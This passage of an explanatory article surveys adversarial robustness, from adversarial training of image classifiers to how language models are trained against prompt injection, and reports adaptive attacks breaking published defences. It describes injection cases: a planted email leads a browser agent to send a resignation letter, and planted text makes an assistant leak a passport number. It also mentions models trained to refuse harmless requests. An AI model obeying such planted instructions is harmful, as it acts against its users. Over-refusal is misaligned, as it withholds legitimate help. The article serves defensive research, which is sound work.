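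If the worst-case loss for a picture is small, no change in the allowed set S fools the network, including changes no attacker has thought of yet. Security specialists like parameterised queries for the same reason. But a developer who trains a network has to trust a search to find the worst-case loss, whereas a programmer who uses a parameterised query knows that its structure is fixed.

### A linear example

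A classifier simple enough to work out by hand shows what this training changes. Suppose it adds up a number of features, each multiplied by a weight, and labels the picture a cat if the total is positive. For pictures of cats, one strong feature typically has the value 1, and the classifier gives it a weight of 1. There are also 100 weak features, each with a typical value of 0.1 and a weight of 0.05. The total for a typical cat, called the margin, is

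1 × 1 + 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 1.5

An attacker may now shift every feature by up to 0.3. To make the cat look less like a cat, he lowers them all. The strong feature drops to 0.7, and each weak feature drops from 0.1 to −0.2:

1 × 0.7 + 100 × (−0.2) × 0.05 = −0.3

The total is negative, so the classifier no longer predicts "cat". The strong feature alone would have left the total at 0.7. The 100 weak features add 0.5 without an attack but subtract 1.0 under attack, because the shift is larger than their values and turns all of them into evidence for the wrong answer.

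A classifier without the weak features has a margin of 1, which falls only to 0.7. The weak features do help on ordinary pictures, however. Suppose that each feature varies independently from one cat to the next, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5. The chance variations in 100 weak features partly cancel out, so adding these features makes the total more reliable:

| Features used | Margin, no attack | Margin, attack | Cats missed, no attack | Cats missed, attack |
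|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and weak | 1.5 | −0.3 | 0.4% | 70% |
| Strong only | 1.0 | 0.7 | 2.3% | 8% |

Ordinary training would produce the classifier in the top row, which a developer who looks only at ordinary performance would also choose. Each unit of weight on a weak feature adds 0.1 to the margin, so training raises the weight. When the training pictures are under attack, each unit subtracts 0.2 instead, so training lowers the weight to zero. The strong feature still adds 0.7 per unit of weight under attack, so the classifier keeps using it.

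The example also shows why the search has to run inside training. Suppose a developer saves the attacked pictures from the original classifier and trains a new one on those alone. Every weak feature in the saved pictures of cats is −0.2, so the new classifier can learn that low values mean "cat" and give each weak feature a weight of −0.05. It classifies the saved pictures correctly, with a margin of 0.7 + 1.0 = 1.7. But a new attacker can raise the weak features to 0.4 instead of lowering them, which changes the margin to 0.7 − 2.0 = −1.3. The new classifier is easier to fool than the original, and its margin on ordinary cats has dropped to 0.5.

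Something similar happens in real networks when S is large and the training attacks are generated with one big step instead of several small ones. Networks that Mądry and colleagues trained this way learned the peculiarities of those attacks, did poorly on ordinary pictures and had no resistance to PGD. Training on attacks generated on another network also doesn't prepare a model for an attacker with access to the model itself.

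*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the usual ten-step search makes each round of training take nine times as much computation. Adversarial training also needs a large network. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against PGD could end up giving every picture the same label, even though ordinary training would have made them accurate.

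### Non-robust features

The weak features in the example correspond to what Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, call non-robust features. They define a feature f as a function that turns an input into a number, and let the label y be +1 or −1. A feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

E [ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ above 0

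It is robustly useful if it still agrees when the attacker picks the worst permitted change:

E [ min y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, over all δ in S, for some γ above 0

A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful. In the example, the strong feature scores 1 without an attack and 0.7 with one, while a weak feature scores 0.1 without an attack and −0.2 with one, so it is non-robust. These scores leave out the rescaling that Ilyas and colleagues apply to make features comparable.

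People recognise a cat by its ears and tail, but a classifier trained only for accuracy may rely instead on some faint texture that predicts the label equally well. Ilyas and colleagues argue that photographs contain many such patterns, that networks learn them, and that attackers exploit them. This would also explain why an attack on one network often works on another, since two networks trained on similar pictures will learn similar patterns.

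They tested the idea by training a network on nothing but these patterns. They took photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, altered each one slightly so that an ordinary classifier assigned it to a different, chosen class, and relabelled it with that class. A picture that plainly showed a dog might now carry the label "cat", and to a person the whole collection looked wrongly labelled. A new network trained on this collection still did well on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. The tiny changes must have contained something that real cats have in common, or the network could not have learned to recognise cats from them.

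In a companion experiment, the researchers rebuilt the training pictures so that, as far as possible, only the features used by an adversarially trained network still predicted the label. A new network trained on these pictures without any attacks was fairly robust. When they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network's features, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness. Much of the weakness seems to come from which patterns a network learns to use, which supports the case for training.

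The explanation probably isn't complete. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that another researcher had built adversarial examples that didn't use non-robust features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots specific to one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes how useful non-robust features are, arguing that if they were as useful as ordinary features, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them.

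Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a geometric account. They started from random noise and adjusted it until a network classified it as, for example, a cat with more than 90% confidence. They repeated this many times and measured how many independent directions the resulting pictures varied in. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the pictures varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible directions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. If the inputs that a network confidently classifies as cats fill nearly the whole space of possible pictures, then any picture of a dog is close to one of them.

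Across 18 networks, those that withstood attacks better had fewer of these directions, but even the most robust had far more than real photographs do. This correlation is backed by a calculation for an idealised shape, but it doesn't establish the cause. It suggests that adversarial training brings networks closer to human perception but still leaves them far from it.

### The record on images

Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network correctly classified 98.8% of ordinary digits from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. It classified 89.3% correctly under their strongest attack, which could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1. An ordinarily trained network's accuracy fell from 99.2% to 6.4% under a much cruder attack.

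Photographs were harder. On CIFAR-10, their network classified 87.3% of unaltered photographs correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same design without adversarial training. It classified 45.8% correctly under a 20-step PGD attack. They called this significant but "still far from satisfactory", and hoped that larger networks would do better.

The method then survived a test that most of its rivals failed. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences that a leading machine learning conference had just accepted. Seven of them relied on disrupting the calculation that tells an attacker which way to change each pixel. This made the usual attacks fail, but inputs that fooled the systems still existed, and attackers who worked around the disruption could find them. The three defeated six of these defences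 completely and one partly. The other two defences were both forms of adversarial training, and one was Mądry's.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, now tests published defences with AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks that searches for bad inputs afresh on each network. The table gives each year's best result for CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8, as of the leaderboard's April 2026 version. It leaves out 2022, when the best result did not improve.

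| Year of publication | Correct, ordinary pictures | Correct, attacked pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| 2018 (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Mądry's network has an impressive record in a field where so many defences have failed. Its accuracy under attack has fallen by less than two percentage points since 2017, despite years of stronger attacks. Four other defences on the same list, published in 2019 and 2020, score between 0% and 1.4%.

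This is still poor security. An attacker can fool the best network on about one in five of the pictures it would otherwise get right, using changes that people hardly see. The top entry still dates from 2024, perhaps partly because many researchers have moved on to language models, as Rando and colleagues describe. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes instead of ten, the best network on RobustBench gets 42.66% of attacked pictures right.

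Even these figures may be too high, because AutoAttack follows the same procedure for every defence. One variant of the leading network scored 75.28% on AutoAttack but 73.10% under an attack better suited to it, and another defence fell from 71.28% to 64.20%.

Robustness also reduces accuracy on ordinary pictures, as it did in the linear example. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared the adversarially trained networks on RobustBench with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The robust networks were on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate, depending on the test, with a gap of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8. Only two were more accurate than their ordinary counterparts, each by about 0.4 points. About half the comparisons are approximate, because nobody had published a figure for the exact design.

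The leading CIFAR-10 network has nearly closed that gap, but Bartoldson and colleagues used 300 million artificial images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train it. They also trained many smaller networks and measured how robustness grew with the size of the network and with the amount and quality of the data. From these trends, they estimated that current methods would need about 10³⁰ operations to match people, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors of the time. A projection over that range is very rough, and a better training method would change it. Still, the estimate makes it unlikely that developers can solve the problem just by scaling up the same method.

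According to the same projection, accuracy on attacked pictures levels off near 90%. In a small study by Bartoldson and colleagues, people also labelled only about 90% of a sample of attacked pictures correctly. In the remaining tenth, the attack had changed the picture so much that the original label no longer fitted, so a model could get a perfect score on this test only by agreeing with some wrong labels.

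### Changes outside the permitted set

The set S stands in for all the changes that shouldn't affect the answer, which nobody knows how to define. S can include too much, as the pictures that confused people show, but it also leaves out many changes that belong in it. For example, tilting a photograph of a cat slightly can change many of its colour values by far more than 8, even though the photograph still shows a cat.

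Adversarial training does not directly train a network to resist changes outside S. In Mądry and colleagues' tests, the digit network trained with a limit of 0.3 lost accuracy sharply once the attacker could slightly exceed that limit. But the same network remained fairly accurate when they limited the overall distance between the original and altered pictures instead of the change to each pixel.

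Training against one kind of change can even make a classifier more vulnerable to another. Suppose the attacker in the linear example can change only one feature, but by as much as 1.2, and picks the strong one. Adversarial training against small shifts in every feature left the classifier relying on the strong one alone, so its margin falls from 1 to −0.2 and it fails. The original classifier also uses the 100 weak features, so its margin falls only from 1.5 to 0.3.

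Rando and colleagues therefore regard resistance to small pixel changes as necessary but not sufficient for a robust image classifier. For images, researchers can at least agree on S, the set of allowed changes, and compare their results. Nobody has a comparable set for emails, because an attacker can reword every sentence of a malicious message without changing the request.

The inner search is also harder with text. PGD can change a pixel slightly and test whether the loss goes up, but it can't change a word by a similarly small amount. Rando and colleagues wrote in 2025 that people were still better than automated methods at finding the worst inputs for language models, whereas automated search had long outperformed people on images. A developer who can't find the worst inputs automatically can't train against them the way Mądry and colleagues did.

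Some researchers still expect jailbreaks to be a conceptually simpler problem than adversarial pictures. A classifier has to label every picture correctly, while a model that must never explain how to build a weapon only has to avoid one kind of answer, whatever the context. The email assistant's task is harder than that, because the user sometimes wants it to forward a message.

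## How language models are trained to resist manipulation

Adversarial training on images relies on a defined set of permitted changes and a fast search for the worst of them, and developers of language models have neither. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, describe how Google DeepMind attacks and trains its Gemini models. They consider it intractable to list every possible attack, so they don't claim that any amount of training makes a model truly robust.

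Searching for attacks is slow because text is discrete. The best-known automatic method for text, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses the model's internal calculations to guess which tokens to swap, and repeats this hundreds of times. *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) reports that GCG takes over 30 minutes per example. At that speed, attacking 10,000 training examples once would take over 5,000 hours of computing, and the attacks would start to go out of date as soon as the model's weights changed.

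A search for attacks also needs a way to measure progress. For an image, the loss rises gradually as the attack improves. The stranger's email succeeds only if the assistant sends the right text to the right address, so an attempt that nearly works gets the same result as one that fails completely. Shi and colleagues had to devise a substitute score that measures how close a failed attempt came to working.

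Developers therefore train on attacks that are easier to produce than the worst-case attack. The earliest methods use a template to insert a second instruction into the input, and later ones use another language model to write the attacks.

### Attacks from a template

Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024), in *StruQ*, tried to give language models something like a parameterised query. The application supplies its instruction and the data separately. An ordinary program then joins the two with reserved markers, after deleting any such markers from the data. It repeats the deletion until none remain, since removing one marker can push the two halves of another together. An attacker therefore can't forge the exact boundary. Unlike with a parameterised query, however, whether the model respects the boundary depends on its training.

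The training examples come from a public collection of ordinary tasks, each with an instruction, usually some data, and a good answer. In one task, the instruction is to write a Python function, and the data specify that the function should determine whether a number is prime. To simulate an attack, a script picks another task at random, such as answering whether dinosaurs exist, and adds it to the end of the data. The target answer is still the Python function.

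Half of the examples stay unchanged, to keep the model useful. In a quarter, the script appends the second task. In the remaining quarter, it first inserts a made-up answer to the original task, so that the second task looks like the next turn of a conversation. The made-up answer must differ from the real one, or the model learns to copy answers from its input. Tasks without data stay unchanged because an attacker would have nowhere to plant text.

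This training doesn't require anyone to write malicious instructions. The dinosaur question is harmless, and the only reason for the model to ignore it is that it appears in the data. By the same rule, however, the model should also ignore the colleague's request for the minutes, so an assistant trained this way could summarise the user's mail but couldn't act on requests in it.

Chen and colleagues tested StruQ on two small open models, using 208 tasks in which the attacker tried to make the model print a fixed phrase. The table shows the share of tasks on which each attack succeeded.

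| Attack | Llama, undefended | Llama, StruQ | Mistral, undefended | Mistral, StruQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest hand-written attack | 96% | 1% | 96% | 2% |
| Attack written by another language model | 97% | 9% | 100% | 36% |
| GCG | 97% | 58% | 99% | 56% |

The models remained about as useful as before. Hand-written attacks almost never succeeded against StruQ, but GCG still succeeded more than half the time. Chen and colleagues think this is because the automated attacks fit the planted text to the task, whereas the attacks used in training were unrelated to the tasks they interrupted. When another language model wrote the attacks on StruQ, 68% of the planted instructions were closely related to the original instruction.

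### Teaching the model which answer to avoid

SecAlign, which shares two of its authors with StruQ, keeps the templates and changes what the training rewards. StruQ minimises

−log p(y_w | x)

where x is the attacked input, y_w is the desired answer and p is the probability that the model gives it. This makes the Python function more likely. In a classifier with ten labels, raising the probability of the right label has to lower the others. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can write about 10⁹⁴ different replies of 20 tokens, so making one of them more likely may hardly affect the reply about dinosaurs.

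SecAlign therefore trains on triples: the attacked input x, the desired answer y_w, and the answer the attacker wants, y_l. Since the dinosaur question came from another training task, its answer is already in the collection, and a script can build all the triples without human help. The loss comes from direct preference optimisation, a standard method for training models to prefer one answer to another:

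−log σ( β log [π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

Here π_θ is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, and π_ref is the same probability for a copy saved before this training began. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = 0.5, and β is set to 0.1. At first the model and its copy are identical, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If training leaves y_w as likely as before but lowers the log-probability of y_l by 40, the number inside σ becomes 0.1 × 40 = 4, σ(4) is 0.98, and the loss drops to 0.02. Further changes can then reduce the loss only slightly. The comparison with the saved copy also helps keep the model from changing too much. A simpler loss that subtracts one log-probability from the other tends to produce incoherent replies.

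In an experiment with Llama-7B, StruQ lowered the average log-probability of the attacker's answer to about −140. SecAlign lowered it to about −300 without making the desired answer less likely.

Chen and colleagues then attacked two models that their developers had already trained to follow instructions. The strongest automated attack succeeded on 89% and 97% of tasks without a defence, on 27% and 45% with StruQ, and on 1% and 8% with SecAlign. No hand-written attack succeeded against SecAlign. Its training had included nothing like the automated attacks, and the attackers had full access to the weights, so the researchers concluded that the defence would also work against future attacks.

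That was too optimistic. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) later broke defences of this type with attacks designed around the models' architecture. The original tests were also narrow. The planted instruction was nearly always the same harmless request to print a certain word, and an attack counted as successful only if the reply began with that word.

### Ranking instructions by source

An email assistant has to follow some of the instructions it reads, so it needs a way to decide which. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) compare earlier models to an operating system that gives every program full control of the machine. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, they trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank instructions by their source. The developer's system message, which sets up the application, ranks highest, followed by the user's messages and then the output of tools, such as search results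 or retrieved emails. The model should follow lower-ranking instructions that fit with the higher ones and ignore those that conflict, or refuse to continue if ignoring them is impossible.

The training data need to include both requests the model should follow and requests it should refuse. A chatbot that sells cars, for instance, should switch to Spanish when a customer asks, but it shouldn't agree to become a gardening adviser.

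To create training examples with legitimate instructions, a language model writes a compound request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, and splits it into parts. A script spreads the parts over different ranks, and the model being trained should answer the whole request. For illegitimate instructions, it should give the answer it would have given without seeing them.

A model asked to translate or summarise a text should not follow any instructions in it. To collect training answers that show this behaviour, Wallace and colleagues first ran a model with an extra warning to treat any instructions in the text as data. They discarded the cases in which GPT-4 judged that an attack in the text had still worked, then trained the model to give the remaining answers without the warning.

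For web browsing, they trained a second language model to plant instructions in search results. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things out and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. The second model was rewarded for confusing the first. The first model was again trained to give the original answer, as if the planted text weren't there.

Wallace and colleagues compared the result with the same model trained without these examples. Robustness improved on every main test, by as much as 63% for attempts to extract the system message. They deliberately left jailbreaks, attempts to extract passwords, and injections through tools other than the browser out of the training data, and robustness to these still rose by up to 34%. Describing the hierarchy in the system message, without any training, worked much less well.

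The trained model also ignored or refused harmless requests more often on two of the tests, one made up of questions about the system message and the other of requests worded like jailbreaks. All of these results are OpenAI's own, and Wallace and colleagues still expected powerful attacks to work.

The first version of the hierarchy doesn't solve the problem of the minutes either. Wallace and colleagues treated every instruction on a web page or in a tool's output as illegitimate, and they list this as something to refine. Others have since added ranks. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five ranks and a loss that penalises severe violations more heavily.

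### Attacks written during training

OpenAI's own later version has four ranks: system, developer, user and tool. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define exactly what the ranking requires. Let B₀ be the set of all possible replies, and let Cᵢ be the replies that the i-th source would accept, starting from the highest rank. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if at least one reply is in both sets

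Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁, otherwise

Suppose the system message requires JSON (a format for structured data), the developer wants every reply to contain the word "kiwi", and the user asks for plain prose. The first instruction limits the model to JSON replies, and the second limits it further to JSON replies that contain "kiwi". None of those is plain prose, so the model ignores the user's request and gives a JSON reply that contains "kiwi".

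The rule gives a clear answer only when a higher source has ruled something out. If the user has told her assistant never to send anything from her bank to outsiders, the rule excludes the stranger's request because it is incompatible with the replies she still allows. But if she has only said "deal with anything routine", the rule does not exclude forwarding the exchange, and the model has to infer the missing restriction by judging what she would want.

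OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes three ways in which training a model to follow an instruction hierarchy can go wrong. The model may fail because a task is hard, and training then teaches it the wrong lesson. If the grader is a second language model, it may misjudge subtle conflicts between instructions. The model being trained may also learn to score well by refusing everything.

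Guo and colleagues designed their training data, also called IH-Challenge, around these problems. Each task consists of a high-ranking instruction, an empty slot for a lower-ranking message, and a short Python program that grades the reply. The instructions are easy for the model to follow and for a program to check, such as a ban on revealing a PIN. A language model wrote the tasks and graders, along with sample replies that should pass or fail. The researchers kept only tasks whose graders sorted the samples correctly, and then reviewed those tasks by hand. They left out jailbreaks because no simple program can tell whether a reply is harmful.

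To discourage blanket refusal, one group of tasks contains harmless requests that an attacker has rewritten to look forbidden. For example, the high-ranking message might include a password and a note that it isn't confidential. The model then fails if it refuses a user who asks for the password in a suspicious way.

During training, another language model without safety restrictions fills the slot:

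1. It proposes a message that might make the model break the high-ranking instruction.
2. A tool inserts the message into the task, runs the model as it currently stands, and reports how the Python program graded the reply.
3. The attacker revises its message in light of the report and tries again, until it stops or uses up its budget of attempts.

The model in training then answers the final message several times, and reinforcement learning makes replies that the grader passes more likely. Training also includes some ordinary tasks, such as writing and using tools, to preserve the model's other abilities.

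This method is closer to Mądry's than the templates were, because it searches for new attacks against the defender's current weights. The attacker's weights stay fixed, but its attacks still get stronger as training goes on, since each has to get past a better defender. But the attacker can propose only a limited number of messages, so the one it chooses may be much weaker than the strongest possible attack.

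### What IH-Challenge achieved

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 Mini, a smaller OpenAI model, on these tasks and called the result GPT-5 Mini-R. All the figures are OpenAI's own. Robustness here means the share of attacked prompts where the model's reply still obeys the highest-ranking instruction.

| Measure | GPT-5 Mini | GPT-5 Mini-R |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness, average of 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
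| OpenAI's static prompt-injection test | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| CyberSecEval 2, a public test | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Unsafe behaviour, with a safety policy in the system message | 6.6% | 0.7% |
| Difficult science questions | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Chat win-rate against o1, an older OpenAI model | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Score for the style users prefer | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The drop in unsafe behaviour is the most interesting result, since the training data contained no jailbreaks. After practising simple rules about PINs and formats, the model also obeyed a written safety policy more reliably when users tried to get around it. The perfect score on prompt injection deserves less weight, because it comes from a static test and the gain on the public test was only 0.03. The score on conflicts between the system message and the developer's instructions was 0.86 both before and after training.

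The model's replies also became slightly worse in ordinary conversation, with a lower win-rate and style score. OpenAI's post lists these results under the heading "No capability regressions", which describes them too favorably.

Guo and colleagues repeated the training without the tasks that guard against over-refusal. Average robustness rose further, from 0.941 to 0.957, but the score for handling harmless requests correctly fell from 0.950 to 0.831, and helpfulness in safety-related conversations from 0.773 to 0.613.

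In a harder test, 127 workers in the United States attacked the models and revised their attacks as they went. Each worker took on ten assignments, and each assignment was to attack one version of the model on one kind of task. Workers who succeeded at the same assignment split a bounty, usually $510, on top of their base pay. This gave them a reason to persist with difficult tasks and to keep their tricks to themselves.

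| Model | Average attempts per assignment | Successful assignments | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 33 | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini-R | 52 | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5 Mini-R with output monitor | 43 | 7.1% | 0.2% |

The output monitor is the same model run a second time, with instructions to check whether the reply obeyed the hierarchy. Training cut the workers' success rate to about a third of what it had been, even though they tried harder. This is much better evidence than the static tests. But most assignments went to 17 workers each, so a success rate of 11.7% means that about two of them succeeded on average, and outside an experiment either one could tell others how.

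Guo and colleagues also froze GPT-5 Mini-R and trained a version of GPT-5 without safety restrictions to attack it. They used reinforcement learning, rewarding the attacker each time it made the frozen model break a rule. The attacks rarely worked at first, but their success rate climbed gradually throughout training. It climbed much more slowly when the output monitor was on.

The monitor's usefulness here is a little surprising, because extra safeguards did poorly with GPT-5 Mini-R in the static tests. Repeating the high-ranking instruction at the end of the input, or having a second model rewrite the reply, made the original GPT-5 Mini more robust and only slightly less capable. The same safeguards reduced GPT-5 Mini-R's ability more, and some also made it less robust. A safeguard may still slow down an attacker who adapts, even if it adds nothing against old attacks.

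### Retraining a browser agent

Developers can keep retraining a model as attackers learn. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes this process for the agent in its Atlas browser, which clicks and types on the user's behalf. OpenAI also trains the attacker, a model that learns through reinforcement learning to find injections that get the agent to do serious harm, such as sending an email or making a bank transfer, sometimes over hundreds of steps.

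OpenAI's attacker can test an injection on a simulator before committing to it. The simulator runs the browser agent on the planted text and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, which the attacker uses to improve the injection. Outsiders can't see that reasoning, so OpenAI hopes its attacker will find weaknesses before they do.

In OpenAI's example, the attacker plants an email in the user's inbox. When the user later asks the agent for an out-of-office reply, the agent finds the email, follows its instructions, and sends the chief executive a letter of resignation in the user's name.

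OpenAI then trains a new version of the agent on such attacks, starting with those that currently succeed. By 22 December 2025, it had released one of these versions to all Atlas users. OpenAI also uses the records to improve monitoring and other safeguards, and it can add techniques from real attacks to the loop. It has kept developing automated attackers and used a later one to train GPT-5.6, as Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues report in *GPT-Red* (2026).

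Software companies also find flaws and ship fixes, but a fix for SQL injection closes off that attack, while retraining a model only makes an attack less likely to work. The post on Atlas doesn't give attack success rates before or after the update, so nobody outside OpenAI can judge how much the loop helps. OpenAI writes that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully" solved.

### Google's figures for Gemini

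Google published such figures in May 2025. In the tests by Shi and colleagues, a user's conversation with Gemini contains a secret, such as a passport number. The attacker plants text in an email or calendar invitation and succeeds if Gemini passes the secret on through a tool. The attacker doesn't know what the conversation contains, so the same text has to work in hundreds of different conversations. Producing a highly successful text against an undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash cost less than $10.

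To train Gemini 2.5 to resist these attacks, Google first generated many varied conversations in which an assistant uses tools and handles private information. The researchers then ran three automated attacks on these conversations, and had a language model rewrite the attack texts that succeeded into many thousands of new ones. To get a good reply to each attack, they ran the model again with a warning in the prompt not to reveal private information, and kept only the replies that carried out the user's request and ignored the planted text. Google trained the model on these replies, and also used reinforcement learning.

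The training included attacks through email but none through the calendar. The researchers then reran the automated attacks from scratch against Gemini 2.5. The table shows how often the best text from each attack obtained a passport number.

| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP (a language model writes and revises the text) | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
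| Actor-Critic (a second model suggests the revisions) | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search (adds meaningless tokens) | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

On average, the attacks' success rate fell by 47 percentage points. Attacks that rely on meaningless tokens almost stopped working, but the drop was much smaller for attacks that use fluent text, and in the calendar test TAP worked nearly as well as before. Gemini 2.5 differs from Gemini 2.0 in many ways besides this training, so the table can't show how much of the change the training caused. Google ran the tests itself, and they cover only the model, without the other protections in Google's products.

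Shi and colleagues also tried 1,799 prompts with texts developed against Gemini 2.0, using tools that were not part of the training. These worked 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. They write that without the new attacks, they would have thought the model was more robust than it was.

The warning Google had used to produce good replies was also a strong defence by itself. TAP's success rate in the calendar test was 94.6% against the trained model, 10.8% against the untrained Gemini 2.0 with the warning, and 6.2% against the trained model with the warning. In this test, a few lines in the prompt protected the model more than the training did. However, the warning would also hinder a user who wants her assistant to give her passport number to an airline. Google detected no such side effect from the training, and Gemini 2.5 did as well as other leading models in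 a public ranking based on users' votes.

### Training attacker and defender together

Google's attacks came from methods that people had designed, and Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety*, think this limits their variety. In their method, ARLAS, one language model learns to write injections while another learns to complete tasks on web pages without leaking the user's information. Most of them work at Google or Google DeepMind. Each round ends in one of three ways:

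| Outcome | Attacker's reward | Agent's reward |
|---|---|---|
| The agent leaks private information | +1 | −1 |
| The agent completes the task | −1 | +1 |
| The agent fails or runs out of steps | −1 | −1 |

Wang and colleagues call this a zero-sum game, which the last row contradicts. That row is still useful because an agent that refuses to do anything also gets −1, so it can't win by refusing too much.

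The models, Gemma3 12B and Qwen3 14B, were at first bad at both roles, attacker and agent, and would rarely have earned a reward to learn from. They therefore began by imitating successful examples from larger models. When attacker and agent then trained against each other, they risked getting stuck in a cycle in which the agent learns to resist a new trick but forgets how to resist an old one, and the attacker goes back to the old one. To prevent this, the agent faced an attacker picked at random from all earlier versions. The attacker always faced the latest agent, so it had to look for new tricks.

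On web tasks held out from training, later versions of the agent leaked less and completed more tasks against any given attacker. The attacker also improved, and when each agent faced the attacker from its own stage of training, attacks succeeded more often at later stages.

The gains were much smaller on AgentDojo, which has different tasks and attacks. Attack success fell from 6.3% to 5.4% for Gemma and from 1.6% to 1.4% for Qwen, while both models completed slightly more tasks. The low starting rates left little room for improvement, especially for Qwen. Wang and colleagues attribute the gains to training against earlier attackers as well as the latest one, because a Gemma agent trained against only the latest had an attack success rate of 6.6%, no better than the untrained model. But SPAG, an older method they adapted for comparison, also trains against only the latest attacker, and its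 rate was 5.4% too.

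## Does resistance carry over to attacks the model was not trained on?

Whether resistance carries over seems to depend on how the attack differs from those used in training. ARLAS trained its agents on web tasks, and they were barely harder to hijack on the AgentDojo benchmark than before. But GPT-5 Mini obeyed a safety policy more reliably after training on the IH-Challenge data, which contained no jailbreaks.

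Suppose a developer has trained the email assistant on many versions of the stranger's email. The stranger can reword his message without changing anything else. He can change his strategy, for instance by presenting the request to forward the bank exchange as routine paperwork instead of ordering it outright. He can pick another goal, such as getting the assistant to recommend a certain supplier. He can also adapt, revising the message in response to what the assistant does and resending it until something works. An adaptive attacker can combine new wording, strategies and goals, so a defence that works against each of them in a static test may still fail against him.

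### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations tested 12 published defences this way in *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025). Most of these defences were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero.

All the attacks follow the same loop. The attacker proposes some texts, runs the defended system on them, scores how close each one came to working, and uses the best to write the next batch. The four families of attack differ in who or what writes the texts:

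- Gradient attacks use the model's internal calculations to pick tokens, as GCG does.
- Reinforcement learning attacks train a language model to write texts that score well.
- Search attacks keep a pool of texts and have a language model produce variations on the best ones.
- Human attackers write their own. More than 500 people took part in an online competition.

For each defence, the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to succeed. The table gives the share of test cases in which the best automated attack worked. An attack could try many texts on the same case.

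| Defence | What it does | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the untrusted text in the prompt | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a prompt tuned to block known jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Retrains the model's internal response to harmful requests | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore instructions in the data | Every case tested |
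| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to prefer the answer to the user's request | 96% |
| Protect AI, Prompt Guard, Model Armor | Detectors | Above 90% each |
| PIGuard | Detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Tests whether the untrusted text distracts a model from a secret task | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the model twice with different requests and compares its actions | 95% |

Meta SecAlign, a successor to SecAlign, uses the same loss, places the attack at the start or end of the data, and uses the model's own replies to clean inputs as the desired answers. AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded against it 2% of the time. Static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching.

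The rows come from different test sets with different definitions of success, so the table doesn't rank the defences. It does show that a low attack success rate on a static test is weak evidence of robustness. Nasr and colleagues remark that defences with near-zero rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break.

The detectors failed because many of the successful texts, like the stranger's email, weren't obviously harmful and didn't tell the model to drop the user's request. A detector that looks at such a text out of context can't flag it without also flagging a lot of ordinary mail. Combining several detectors didn't stop the attacks, although the researchers still think detectors are useful against unsophisticated attackers.

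People did even better than the automated attacks. On a subset of cases that both attempted, the search attack succeeded in 69% and the human participants collectively in 100%. A case counted as a human success if even one of the hundreds of participants succeeded, but once one person finds an attack, everybody else can use it.

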